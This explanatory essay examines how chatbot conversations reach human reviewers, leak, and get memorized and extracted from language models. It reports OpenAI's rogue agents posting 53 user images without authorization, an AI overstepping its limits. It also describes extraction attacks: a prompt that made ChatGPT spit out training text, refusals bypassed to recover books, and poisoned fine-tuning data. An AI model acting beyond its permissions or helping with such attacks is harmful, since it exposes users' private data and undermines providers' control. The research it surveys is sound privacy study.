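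Meta replied that it intentionally limits what contractors see, but that those on AI personalization projects may access certain personal information, as its privacy policies allow. This is probably true, and it shows how little users learn from a policy that allows such access. Smith also points out that the practice is older than chatbots. In 2019 journalists found that Apple contractors were listening to sensitive Siri recordings and that thousands of Amazon workers were transcribing Alexa clips.

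*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) uses leaked internal documents and real prompts to show that people also read ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these conversations contain sensitive personal information. Constantin reports that hundreds of contractors do this reading. OpenAI anonymizes the chats first but acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). A stranger can do very little with the fact that somebody with a BRCA2 variant has a brother who had prostate cancer at 51. Malki and colleagues' survey showed that some people would object anyway.

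Providers have a good reason to have people review conversations, since software cannot always tell whether an answer helped a frightened person. But letting a provider train a model on a conversation is different from letting a stranger read it, and one setting does not always control both. Microsoft lets Copilot users turn off training but not human review, which it says it needs to investigate suspected abuse. People may therefore still read the chats of users who have turned off training.

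### Exposure that never involves the model

Some of the largest known exposures of conversations did not involve training. *Position*, by Niloofar Mireshghallah and Tianshi Li, collects several. ChatGPT lets users create a link to share a conversation, and in 2025 Google's search results began to include conversations shared this way. More than 370,000 Grok conversations became searchable after users pressed a share button. In the same year, according to eWeek, chats that people made public through Meta's AI app included medical questions, home addresses and tax records.

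These users had all pressed "share", so their cases suggest that opt-in alone doesn't solve the problem. ChatGPT even had a separate box to tick if the user wanted search engines to find the chat, which OpenAI withdrew after the press coverage. Consent has to be specific, and a user who sends someone a link agrees to let that person read the chat, not to have it published.

Security failures can expose conversations without any action by the user. Mireshghallah and Li describe a DeepSeek database that researchers found open to the public in January 2025, with over a million lines of logs that included chat histories. Six months later, reports emerged of a flaw that had let Meta AI users see other people's private prompts.

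Courts can also override a user's choices. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. While the order applied, chats that consumers deleted disappeared from their screens, but OpenAI kept them, whether or not the consumers had allowed training. Business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data were exempt. OpenAI contested the order, and the users whose chats it covered were not parties to the case.

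Joan's doctor has a legal duty to keep the letter confidential, but a chatbot provider has no equivalent duty. In remarks quoted by Pham and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the sensitive things people tell ChatGPT that in a lawsuit "we could be required to produce that". No setting can prevent such disclosure. A provider can only reduce the risk by keeping less data, so it matters that some terms allow storage for years.

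### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites without authorization. The agents had access to de-identified user data because the company trains on it, so the training setting did make a difference in this case. OpenAI called the episode "not an appropriate use of this data". *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sites did not publicly list the links and that the hosts have since removed most of the images. *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the company declined to say when the agents had posted the images, or whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated.

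All 53 images came from accounts that allowed training. People who had opted out were not at risk, but many users had training on by default. Fifty-three is a tiny number for a service of ChatGPT's size, and perhaps none of the images showed anything private. Joan would have been at risk if she had photographed the clinic's letter instead of pasting its text. The public version of Privacy Filter works only on text, so faces and photographed pages need other protection, such as the blurring that Microsoft describes.

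OpenAI also said that it could not link the images back to accounts, because it removes account details before training. This protected users, since anyone who came across a picture had no account name to go with it. It also meant that OpenAI could not tell the people affected, so they could not check what had leaked or ask a host to take it down. Privacy policies usually present de-identification only as a benefit to users and leave out this drawback. OpenAI could have warned everyone whose account allowed training, but that would have alarmed an enormous number of people over 53 pictures. Alternatively, a provider could keep a locked record of which account each item came from and open it only after a leak, but a court or an intruder could open it too.

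### Whether memorization gets too much attention

Mireshghallah and Li think privacy researchers focus on the wrong risks. They classified 1,322 privacy papers from leading machine learning, language processing and security conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4 percent were about models leaking their training data. Another 43.6 percent addressed the direct exposure of chats, mostly with techniques for computing on data privately or without collecting it in one place. Under 8 percent covered everything else, including 2 percent on leaks through AI agents. They argue that people are harmed by misleading consent screens, breaches, court orders and inferences about them, none of which requires a model to repeat its training data.

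The September 2026 leak, a year after their paper, supports their argument because OpenAI's agents exposed images directly, without any model reproducing them from its weights. The scale of the incidents also supports it, since hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations reached search engines through a simple button.

Their count is weaker evidence than it looks. They counted almost as many papers on direct exposure as on training data, so their complaint is really that those papers propose the wrong remedies. They also surveyed technical conferences, where one would expect technical problems to dominate. Fixing a misleading share button is a design problem, and changing a court's power over chat logs requires legislation. Interface researchers and lawyers do study such problems, but mostly publish elsewhere.

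The harms are also hard to compare by counting incidents. Journalists can find an open database or an indexed chat, but if a model gave a stranger a passage of Joan's letter, the stranger would probably take it for invented text, and neither the stranger nor Joan would report it. Removing something from trained weights is also much harder than closing a database or asking a host to take a picture down.

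Mireshghallah and Li limit their claim that memorization is overrated to the exact repetition of pre-training data, especially text that appeared fewer than four times. They consider memorization in post-training a real and understudied risk, because developers use smaller datasets at that stage, go over them more often, and commonly include material from users.

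## What a model keeps of the conversations it is trained on

If Joan's conversation gets past the filter and into a training set, its only effect on the model is to shift the weights very slightly. The model has no stored copy of the conversation to search. The shifts from most texts blend together and make the model a little better at English, or at explaining genetic tests. Sometimes, though, the weights retain enough of one text for the model to reproduce a passage of it.

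### Why a model retains some examples

In theory, a model could predict its training text perfectly by remembering what followed every passage, as Savine (2024) notes in *AI Safety*, a thesis on models trained with medical text. Training sets are far too large for that, so a model has to improve mostly by learning patterns that help with many texts at once. These patterns can't predict every word. A model that has learned English and some medicine will expect "cancer" after "my brother had prostate", but nothing in other people's texts would lead it to expect "Hartley" after "Denis". Training can make that surname much more likely only if the weights keep something about Joan's message in particular.

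Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Secret Sharer* how readily a language model can memorize personal details. They trained a small model on five megabytes of financial news plus one sentence containing a social security number. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest. It had memorized the number even though it was too small to store all its training data and the number did not help it predict financial news. Stopping the training early did not prevent this, because memorization began long before the model stopped improving on new text.

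Memorizing a rare example can also be useful. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considered programs that sort things into categories, such as photographs of animals. Suppose only one of 50,000 training photographs shows a bird walking under water. If such pictures also make up about one in 50,000 of those the program will later classify, remembering that this one showed a bird will help it get the others right. If no such picture ever appears again, remembering it gains nothing. A single example does not show which is the case, so a program can be accurate on rare kinds of picture only if it also memorizes some that never recur.

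Feldman calculated how much accuracy a program loses by not memorizing, using a collection with 50,000 kinds of item in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 items, about 17 percent are the only ones of their kind. A program that fails to fit them makes about seven more mistakes per hundred than the best possible program, which makes about 15 per hundred if there are ten categories. Accuracy also falls in experiments. On photographs of house numbers, a training method that limits what a model can take from any one example reached 82.7 percent accuracy, compared with 92.8 percent for ordinary training. The loss can be larger for groups that are uncommon in the data.

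A provider could fairly use this argument, since someone with an unusual condition may get a better answer from a model that has retained something from the few earlier conversations about it. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear whether the theory's results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of them. Even if the theory holds for chatbots, it supports retaining the link between an unusual question and its correct answer, but not Denis's surname, which will never help answer anyone else's question.

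### How researchers measure memorization

The simplest test of memorization is to give a model the beginning of a training text, often 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and see whether it continues with the exact words that followed. This test misses a passage with one changed comma, so many researchers also count near-verbatim matches, such as output that is at least 90 percent similar, character by character.

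These tests can overestimate how much a model has memorized. A model that correctly states the value of 2 to the power of 100 may have calculated it, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on carefully deduplicated text and found that, once the training sets were large enough, the models completed training passages correctly no more often than passages they had never seen.

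Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that tests of a model's output also underestimate what the weights hold, because they find only what known methods can extract. A model might also retain the fact that a Denis Hartley had prostate cancer without being able to reproduce Joan's sentence about it.

Counterfactual memorization avoids the overcounting by comparing models trained with an example to models trained without it. Savine gives the definition, here in slightly simpler notation:

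mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), where S includes x] − E[M(A(S′), x), where S′ does not include x]

Here *x* is the example, and S and S′ are training sets drawn from the same data. A(S) is the model trained on S, M is a score for how well that model does on *x*, and E is the average over many such training sets. Suppose M is the probability that a model gives "Hartley" after "my brother Denis". If the average is 30 percent for models trained with Joan's conversation and close to zero for the others, the memorization score is about 0.3. For "cancer" after "my brother had prostate", both averages might be 90 percent. The score would then be zero, although the model completes her sentence correctly. The drawback is that working out the averages takes many training runs.

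Carlini and colleagues introduced exposure, a measure of memorization that needs only one training run. Researchers invent a secret, such as a random nine-digit number, and insert it in the training data. After training, they rank it against all the other secrets they could have inserted, by the probability the model assigns to each.

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

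Nine digits allow a billion possibilities, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9.

| Rank of the true number | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1st | 29.9 |
| 1,000th | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000th | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000th | 1.0 |

A number that had no effect on the model could fall anywhere in the ranking, so its exposure would be one bit or less about half the time. At an exposure of 19.9 bits, someone who tried the numbers in the model's order would reach the right one on the thousandth attempt, while trying them in random order would take half a billion attempts on average.

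A model may not produce a secret unprompted, even if the secret has high exposure. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, a planted number beginning with 2 ranked first out of a billion, yet the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0. An ordinary user would probably never have seen the number, but someone who knew its first few digits or searched systematically could have recovered it.

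### Repetition, size and rarity

Repetition is the longest-documented cause of memorization. Carlini and colleagues planted a number in the training data of a small translation system. After one appearance, the system was about a thousand times more likely than chance to produce the number, and after four it had memorized the number completely. Memorization was much weaker in Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences in emails and was trained on billions of word sequences from the emails of millions of users. It was only about a thousand times more likely than chance (an exposure of about 10 bits) to produce even phrases that the researchers had planted 10,000 times, and very rare phrases showed no sign of memorization.

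The contrast arises partly because a large training set dilutes any one text. *Hubble* (2025) describes models built to study this effect. They have one or eight billion parameters (weights) and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens that included planted passages.

Larger models retain more of their training data. *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the Pythia models, which differ in size but share the same training data. The share of test passages that the models memorized roughly tripled from the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to the largest, with 12 billion. Earlier researchers had already found that the passages were extractable, so the comparison between sizes is more informative than the memorization rate itself.

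Morris and colleagues estimated how much a model can memorize in total. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could do better than chance only by storing them. However much data they used, the models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on another family of small models, which stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the figure evidently depends on the model and the training. The 2026 experiment also measured only how much the models stored, which may be less than they could hold.

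Even the higher estimate leaves very little room per text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per token. If that capacity were divided evenly, Joan's conversation of perhaps 600 tokens would get just over one bit, enough to record the answer to one yes-or-no question.

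Models memorize some training text more than the rest. Morris and colleagues examined a small model trained mainly on English text, with more data than it had capacity to store. The passages it memorized most were those with the rarest words, although none had appeared twice. Seventeen of the top twenty contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token. Large chatbots are trained on a great deal of Japanese, but the same effect could expose people who write in a language that is rare in the training data, or whose messages are full of unusual names and terms.

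### Conversations in post-training

Dilution protects a conversation much less if it enters the model in post-training, when the datasets are smaller. OLMo 2, an open model whose developers have published its training data, was pre-trained on 22.4 terabytes of text. The first stage of its post-training used 939,000 example exchanges, the second 378,000 and the third only 29,900.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested whether OLMo 2 had retained those exchanges. They prompted the model up to a million times with only the markers that open a user's turn, and it wrote a user's question and then an answer. When they compared a sample of these outputs with the first-stage exchanges character by character, hardly any were similar enough to count as memorized. They found far more matches when they used another model to score similarity in meaning,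 and they estimate that comparing characters undercounts memorization by at least a factor of ten. One output repeated an arithmetic question from the training set with the same correct answer and much the same working, but different wrong options. Its similarity score was 0.70 by characters and 0.99 by meaning.

Barbero and colleagues also studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained on mathematical problems by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts at an answer more likely. This method does not directly train the model to produce the questions, but the model repeated some of them word for word. For some questions, the probability the model gave to the exact wording rose from about one in 100 billion before this training to one in 100,000 after it. The researchers could not identify the mechanism. Much of what users write in conversations is questions, so a provider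 cannot assume that a model won't memorize them just because training targets the answers.

These results do not mean that chatbots retain a tenth or a half of what users tell them. OLMo 2's post-training data consists of exchanges chosen to improve the model, and Open-Reasoner-Zero's consists of public mathematical problems. The examples OLMo 2 retained best tended to resemble text from earlier in its training or to appear in many versions. These traits are typical of school mathematics but not of family medical history.

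Matching by meaning is also a loose test for privacy. Changing the wrong options in an arithmetic question hardly matters, but a model that told Joan's story about somebody called Peter Marsh would not have exposed Denis. A changed name doesn't protect someone whose story identifies them, such as the head teacher of an island's only school. Character matching could miss an output that gave the head teacher's diagnosis in different words, even though islanders would know who it described.

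### Where the private detail appears

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) studied how a detail's position in a conversation affects memorization. They planted four-digit codes in customer-service exchanges and used them to fine-tune an open model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. As is common in post-training, the model learned to produce only the replies. Every reply contained the code, while the customer's message contained either the code or "[redacted]" in its place.

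When the message contained the code, the model learned to copy it and retained almost nothing. The median exposure was below 1.2 bits, out of a possible 13.3, after the code had appeared 64 times. When the message did not contain the code, the model could produce the right reply only by memorizing the code, and the median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances. In a similar test with a model that reads screenshots, exposure stayed at about 1.4 bits even after a visible code had appeared 128 times.

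This is fairly good news for Joan, because she typed Denis's name and a reply that mentions "Denis" only copies it from her message. But if a filter deletes the name from her message and misses it in the reply, the model can no longer copy the name and has to memorize it to predict it. This could happen, because the tests of OpenAI's Privacy Filter showed that it catches the same kind of detail in some contexts and misses it in others. A provider can reduce the risk by removing a name from the whole conversation once the filter finds it anywhere.

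Replies often rework what the user wrote instead of copying it. Schwarzschild and colleagues approximated this by disguising the code in the message, for example as a binary number or a list of fruits. The model then generally memorized the code more than when the message gave it plainly and less than when the message left it out. It is uncertain whether the same holds when a reply paraphrases a clinic letter.

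Timing had a large effect too, but its direction depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the weights. The table shows the median exposure, again out of 13.3, for codes that appeared eight times in replies but not in messages.

| Where the code appeared in training | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| Middle fifth | 8.7 | 8.2 |
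| Last fifth | 13.3 | 1.3 |

Other people's data also affected how much the model retained. In the screenshot test, codes that the model saw only once had a median exposure of 4.1 bits, which rose to 7.0 bits when the training data also included other codes that appeared eight or 16 times. So the chance that a model retains a conversation depends partly on what else is in the training set and on technical settings that the provider may choose long after the user has agreed.

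### Real medical records and invented patients

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used 26,306 real discharge summaries from a German hospital instead of planted codes. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from the summaries, so patients' and doctors' names appeared in the input but not in the output the models were trained to produce. That is probably the closest published match to what happens to Joan's own words in post-training.

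The models reproduced very few names from the data. The researchers gave the smallest Llama model the exact words that came before a name and took its most likely continuation. It got one name right before fine-tuning and one after. When they also supplied the first letter, it gave 25 correct answers before fine-tuning and 91 after, but these covered only 15 different names in each case. Fine-tuning did make the model noticeably more confident about the names in the data, so it left some trace. Larger models produced more correct names, but often just as many before fine-tuning as after, which suggests that they were guessing well.

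How often a name occurred in the records explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and how useful the name is to the task matter more. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. Repetition therefore seems to predict memorization less well for real records than for planted codes, and a model may still memorize a name that appears only once.

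In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on small datasets of multi-turn medical and legal conversations, to which they had added invented personal details. They then tried to recover a particular person's email address, city or date of birth. They recovered some of these details, and were considerably more likely to succeed when they knew even a little about the person's situation. Their method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many chatbot services do not show. The finding is still worrying for users because the people most likely to look for someone's secrets are those who already know something about them.

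### How far this applies to personal conversations

Most personal conversations appear only once in the training data, which is the strongest reason to expect a model to retain little of them. But some of their content can still be repeated. A provider may run through a post-training dataset more than once, so the model sees the same conversation several times. People return to the same illness or lawsuit in chat after chat, repeating the same names. Clinics also write to many patients from the same template. If several patients paste their letters into a chatbot, the model may learn the standard wording, which could then prompt it to reproduce the details specific to one patient.

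The risk to users also depends on how unusual their messages are. A request to shorten a cover letter resembles thousands of others, and a model can learn from it without retaining its details. A message that mentions a rare gene variant, a foreign surname and a small town is harder to predict from other people's text, so retaining it reduces the model's training error more. People who ask about unusual things therefore probably face a higher risk than average, and retention may also harm them more. No study has tested this directly by controlling a model's training on a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

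The evidence partly supports both sides. A defender of the current default can say that a single conversation used in pre-training almost always leaves next to nothing in the model, and that tests recovered very few names after fine-tuning on real hospital records. A critic can answer that conversations are diluted much less in post-training, that some tests badly undercount what models retain, and that a median is a poor guide to the risk for the unluckiest users. If 100 million people each faced a one-in-a-million chance that a model would retain something private, about 100 of them would still be affected.

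### What outsiders have not measured

Nobody outside the companies knows how much a leading chatbot has retained from its users' conversations. Outsiders also lack the facts needed to estimate it, including how many conversations go into each stage of training, how often they are repeated, whether models are ever trained to predict users' own messages, and what learning rates the developers use. Barbero and colleagues had to use models whose post-training data is public. The OpenAI researchers who planted the codes also used open models, and Schwarzschild and colleagues state that their results do not directly show how great the risk is for real private records.

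Providers could measure how much a chatbot memorizes from its training conversations. Google has done something similar with Smart Compose, which learned from private emails. Researchers planted phrases of their own in the training data, trained the full model and published its exposure, a measure of how strongly it had memorized those phrases. Google could then limit the use of rare phrases and how much the model learned from any small group of users. It has since reported tests of whether some of its language models could reproduce planted or sampled training text. No provider appears to have published such figures for chatbot conversations.

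A provider could add invented clinic letters with invented names to a real batch of conversations, run the batch through its usual filters and training, and count how many of the letters the finished model had retained. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another, and at several points in training, because a low result in one test does not guarantee a low result in the next. The provider could then tell users the results for its current model. It would have to repeat the test for each new model, since a different learning rate or mix of conversations could change the results.

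## Whether other people can get conversations out of a model

Suppose the filters missed Denis's name and a new model retained a passage of Joan's conversation. Other people could learn about the family from the model only if it wrote the passage in a reply to them. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, in which a model retains text, from extraction, in which it writes that text out. Anyone who saw the passage would also need a reason to think it described a real family, since chatbots readily invent patients and letters.

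### What early attacks recovered

The first large demonstration used GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of public web pages. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 passages with the model and picked out those it predicted unusually well, for example by comparing its probabilities with a smaller model's. They checked 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI helped them confirm that 604 were word-for-word copies of training text. Most were news stories, error logs, software licences and the like, but 46 named people who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One contained the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in a single training document.

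Repetition within one document was enough to cause memorization. A web page in the training data listed the same links many times, and the largest version of GPT-2 could reproduce the links that appeared at least 33 times. It failed on the tested links that appeared 17 times or fewer.

Three years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tried similar methods on ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. At first, only 0.02 percent of its output belonged to long passages copied from the web, less than for much smaller models. Then they found an unusual prompt that made the model drop its chatbot style and reproduce training text about 150 times as often. For $200, they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages. They examined 15,000 outputs for personal details and found real, memorized ones in about 17 percent. Of the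 outputs that appeared to contain personal details, 86 percent contained real ones.

The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. Their method did not work on the other commercial models they tried, but it showed that training GPT-3.5 to behave like an assistant had hidden the memorized text without removing it. An ordinary memorization test would have missed most of that text, because when the researchers gave the model the beginnings of passages it had already reproduced, it completed them correctly only 3.5 percent of the time.

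### Books from commercial chatbots

More recent commercial models also reproduce long texts. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of well-known books, asked for the rest, and kept asking it to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

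| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests | Refused at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

When a model refused, the researchers used a known method to get around the refusal, which took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter, although it had memorized more. It sometimes refused a request and later accepted the identical one, and the researchers recovered more text when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals.

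These are the most striking results, but most of the experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less. The method failed at the first step on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a much less famous novel, and for a novel published after the companies had finished collecting training data. The second failure suggests that the method was not producing matches by chance. Famous books probably appear in training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, whereas Joan pasted her letter once. The experiments show that safeguards on commercial chatbots can fail, but they provide little evidence about how much a chatbot retains of text it has seen once.

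Researchers can also easily overstate how much text they have extracted from a model. The usual minimum for claiming extraction is a match of 50 tokens, about 37 words, because shorter matches can arise by coincidence. Cooper, who worked on both the ChatGPT and the book experiments, criticizes a 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for counting matches as short as five words. The paper reported that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. The researchers had given the models detailed plot summaries of the target passages, so a capable model could have rebuilt some phrases from the summaries. Even a model they had trained further on invented stories scored 19.4 percent for *The Handmaid's Tale* on the same measure.

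Most private details are much shorter than 37 words, which makes leaks of them hard to identify. "My brother Denis Hartley had prostate cancer at 51" is nine words long. If someone asks a chatbot when Denis Hartley had prostate cancer, the question supplies almost everything except the age, and a model that has no information about him may well give a plausible one. A rule that counts only long matches would miss a leak like Joan's, while a rule that counts short ones would treat many made-up answers as leaks. Researchers can avoid this only if they have a list of the real details to check against.

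### Email addresses and booking records

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 86,689 email addresses from the Enron emails, a large public collection of one company's correspondence, to test seven open models trained on those emails. In each run, the largest model, GPT-J-6B (six billion parameters), received 5,000 near-empty prompts that contained nothing from any real email. It produced an average of 374 real addresses per run, along with about 4,600 that were not on the list. Some of the 374 may have been lucky guesses, since many Enron addresses follow a pattern based on the person's name, but a correct guess still reveals the person's contact details.

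The researchers also counted how often each address appeared in the training data. The table combines all their runs, which produced 315,000 replies.

| Times in the training data | Addresses | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

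The rate hardly changed until an address had appeared more than a dozen times, then climbed steeply. Phone numbers followed much the same pattern, except that even numbers that had appeared only once came out 1.4 percent of the time.

The wording of the request probably matters more for details that a model has seen less often. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, gave open models roughly 150 words of the web text that came just before a phone number, email address or Twitter handle. The models sometimes supplied the missing detail even when the researchers had translated the text into Italian, Spanish, French or German. They supplied it much less often after a loose paraphrase, even one in English. A stranger who knew only the gist of Joan's letter would therefore be unlikely to recover the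 rest.

*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers bots that book restaurants and travel, whose training data is closer to chatbot conversations than web pages or office emails are. Such a bot turns what the customer types into a short record, for example the restaurant, the time, the number of people and a phone number, and then replies. The researchers made bots generate many of these records and ranked them by how likely they were to come from the training data. With no prior knowledge, at best 67 percent of the highest-ranked single details and 26 percent of the highest-ranked complete records were in the training data. When the researchers supplied part of a record, the best figure for complete records rose above 70 percent. Someone who knows where a colleague ate on Friday would therefore have a much better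 chance of finding out the rest of the booking.

Zhang and colleagues did not try to recover the customers' own sentences, because developers train these bots to produce only the records and replies. They conclude that the bots do not memorize the sentences at all. That is too strong as a general rule, since Barbero and colleagues found that a model could repeat questions its training had not directly taught it to produce. Even if a bot does not memorize a customer's sentence, it may memorize a condensed record containing the same facts.

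In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned four open models on about 5,000 questions, mainly in mathematics and coding, to simulate a provider that trains on what its users submit. They sent each model tens of thousands of requests and looked only at the text it returned. One model reproduced 1.9 percent of the questions almost word for word, and another reproduced 2.4 percent. Those rates rose to 5.9 and 8.8 percent when the researchers first added 50 specially written examples to the training data. The best filter they tried missed most of these examples.

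This matters for chatbots because anyone can open an account and leave training switched on, so an attacker might influence the training data as well as question the finished model. But the experiment probably exaggerates the danger for an ordinary user. In the main tests, the models were trained to produce the questions as well as the answers, with three passes through the data. A large provider would mix each person's conversations with many more than 5,000 others, so an attacker might need far more than 50 examples. A model can also reinvent a standard mathematics question more easily than a family's medical history.

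### What closed services withhold

Someone who downloads an open model controls its entire input and can see the probabilities behind every word. Commercial services withhold much of this. Barbero and colleagues' attack on OLMo 2 depended on controlling the markers that open a user's turn. On a closed service, the provider adds the markers and closes the user's turn before the model starts, so the model begins with an answer instead of continuing as the user. Zhang and colleagues needed the probabilities to rank their records, and Carlini and colleagues used them to pick out memorized passages, but many services return only text.

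Commercial models, however, are generally much larger than those in these experiments, and larger models retain more. In one family of open models that differed only in size, Makhlouf and colleagues found that a model about nine times larger produced about 40 times as many real email addresses. Commercial models also learn from far more text, which reduces the influence of each item. Nobody outside the companies can say how these effects balance, so results on open models are a poor guide to the exact rates for commercial ones.

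Some companies let customers train their own copy of a model further, which can also bring back text that the standard version withholds. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javier Rando used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from the altered ChatGPT. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, tested the idea on small open models. They taught the models pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron collection, then trained them on unrelated text until they could recall fewer of the pairs. Briefly training each model on its own guesses at addresses then raised the share of correct addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points, and it helped even when the guesses were about different people.

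To test whether the extra training had only made a model better at guessing Enron addresses, Li and colleagues applied it to two matched versions of a model. The version that had seen the addresses before improved from 42 to 63 percent, while the version that had never seen them did not improve. The effect was weak for random strings, so an account number may be harder to recover than an address that resembles its owner's name. The method also requires retraining the model and seeing its probabilities, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot do.

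A company that publishes a model's weights gives up all these protections at once. It can fix a fault in its own service, but it cannot recall copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek, for example, publishes weights and its policy permits training on chats, although that does not show that the published models were trained on them. Makhlouf and colleagues did their experiments in 2026 on models that were several years old.

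### How far the safeguards can be trusted

Providers can fairly say that most conversations are unlikely to be extracted. Researchers rarely extracted details that appeared only once in the training data, even from open models. Most of the email addresses that GPT-J-6B produced were made up, so a stranger would have trouble telling which were real. Refusals made the book experiments harder, and some models also have filters that check replies for copied text. None of these researchers recovered a private conversation from a commercial chatbot.

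The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that chats don't leak this way. Researchers need a copy of the original text to confirm an extraction, which is why they work with novels, web pages and public emails. Nobody outside the company has a copy of Joan's chat to compare with a model's output. Only the provider could search its models' replies for passages from its own training conversations.

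The safeguards have a mixed record. Ahmed and colleagues got past the filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro by changing how they made their requests. They told all four companies about their results in September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some of the systems. In late November they noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's app, which protects the app's users but does not change what the model has memorized.

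These safeguards also target copyrighted books more than personal facts. A company can check a reply against a library of known novels, but to check it against everything users have typed, the company would have to store their conversations, which creates another risk.

### The risk to one user

Without providers' own figures, the experiments allow only a rough estimate. If a typical user mentions her email address in one conversation and the provider trains on it, the address would first have to get past the provider's filter. In the hardest of OpenAI's published tests, its Privacy Filter missed just under 4 percent of email addresses. In the Enron tests, about one in 600 addresses seen once came out at some point during 315,000 replies. Multiplying the two rates gives about one chance in 16,000 that somebody making a similar effort would recover her address.

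Her risk is higher if the conversation goes into a small post-training set and the model learns to produce her own words. Furukawa and Oprea recovered about 2 percent of questions in those conditions, which gives odds of about one in 1,300 after applying the same filter. But the provider may never select her conversation, and outsiders have less access to a commercial model than the researchers had to theirs. The model's replies can also contain only a limited number of addresses from millions of users, so multiplying these odds by the number of users would overstate the total. One in a thousand is a cautious upper estimate for a typical user, and the real figure is probably far lower. A much larger model or a better attack could make that estimate too low.

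The estimate is much less certain for someone who repeats the same unusual details. Suppose a user types her address in 50 conversations and the provider trains on all of them. Filters do not miss at random, so a filter that fails to recognise her address once may fail every time, and the Enron rate for addresses seen 50 times or more is about one in four. If the filter instead missed 4 percent of mentions at random, about two would survive, and the rate for addresses seen two or three times is about one in 300. The same repeated failure could happen with a name in a language that the filter handles badly.

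Neither figure covers the head teacher of the island's only school, whose story contains nothing for the filter to remove. If he talked to the chatbot about his diagnosis every week, the story would reach the training data each time in different words. Researchers have not measured whether retelling a story has the same effect as repeating an address.

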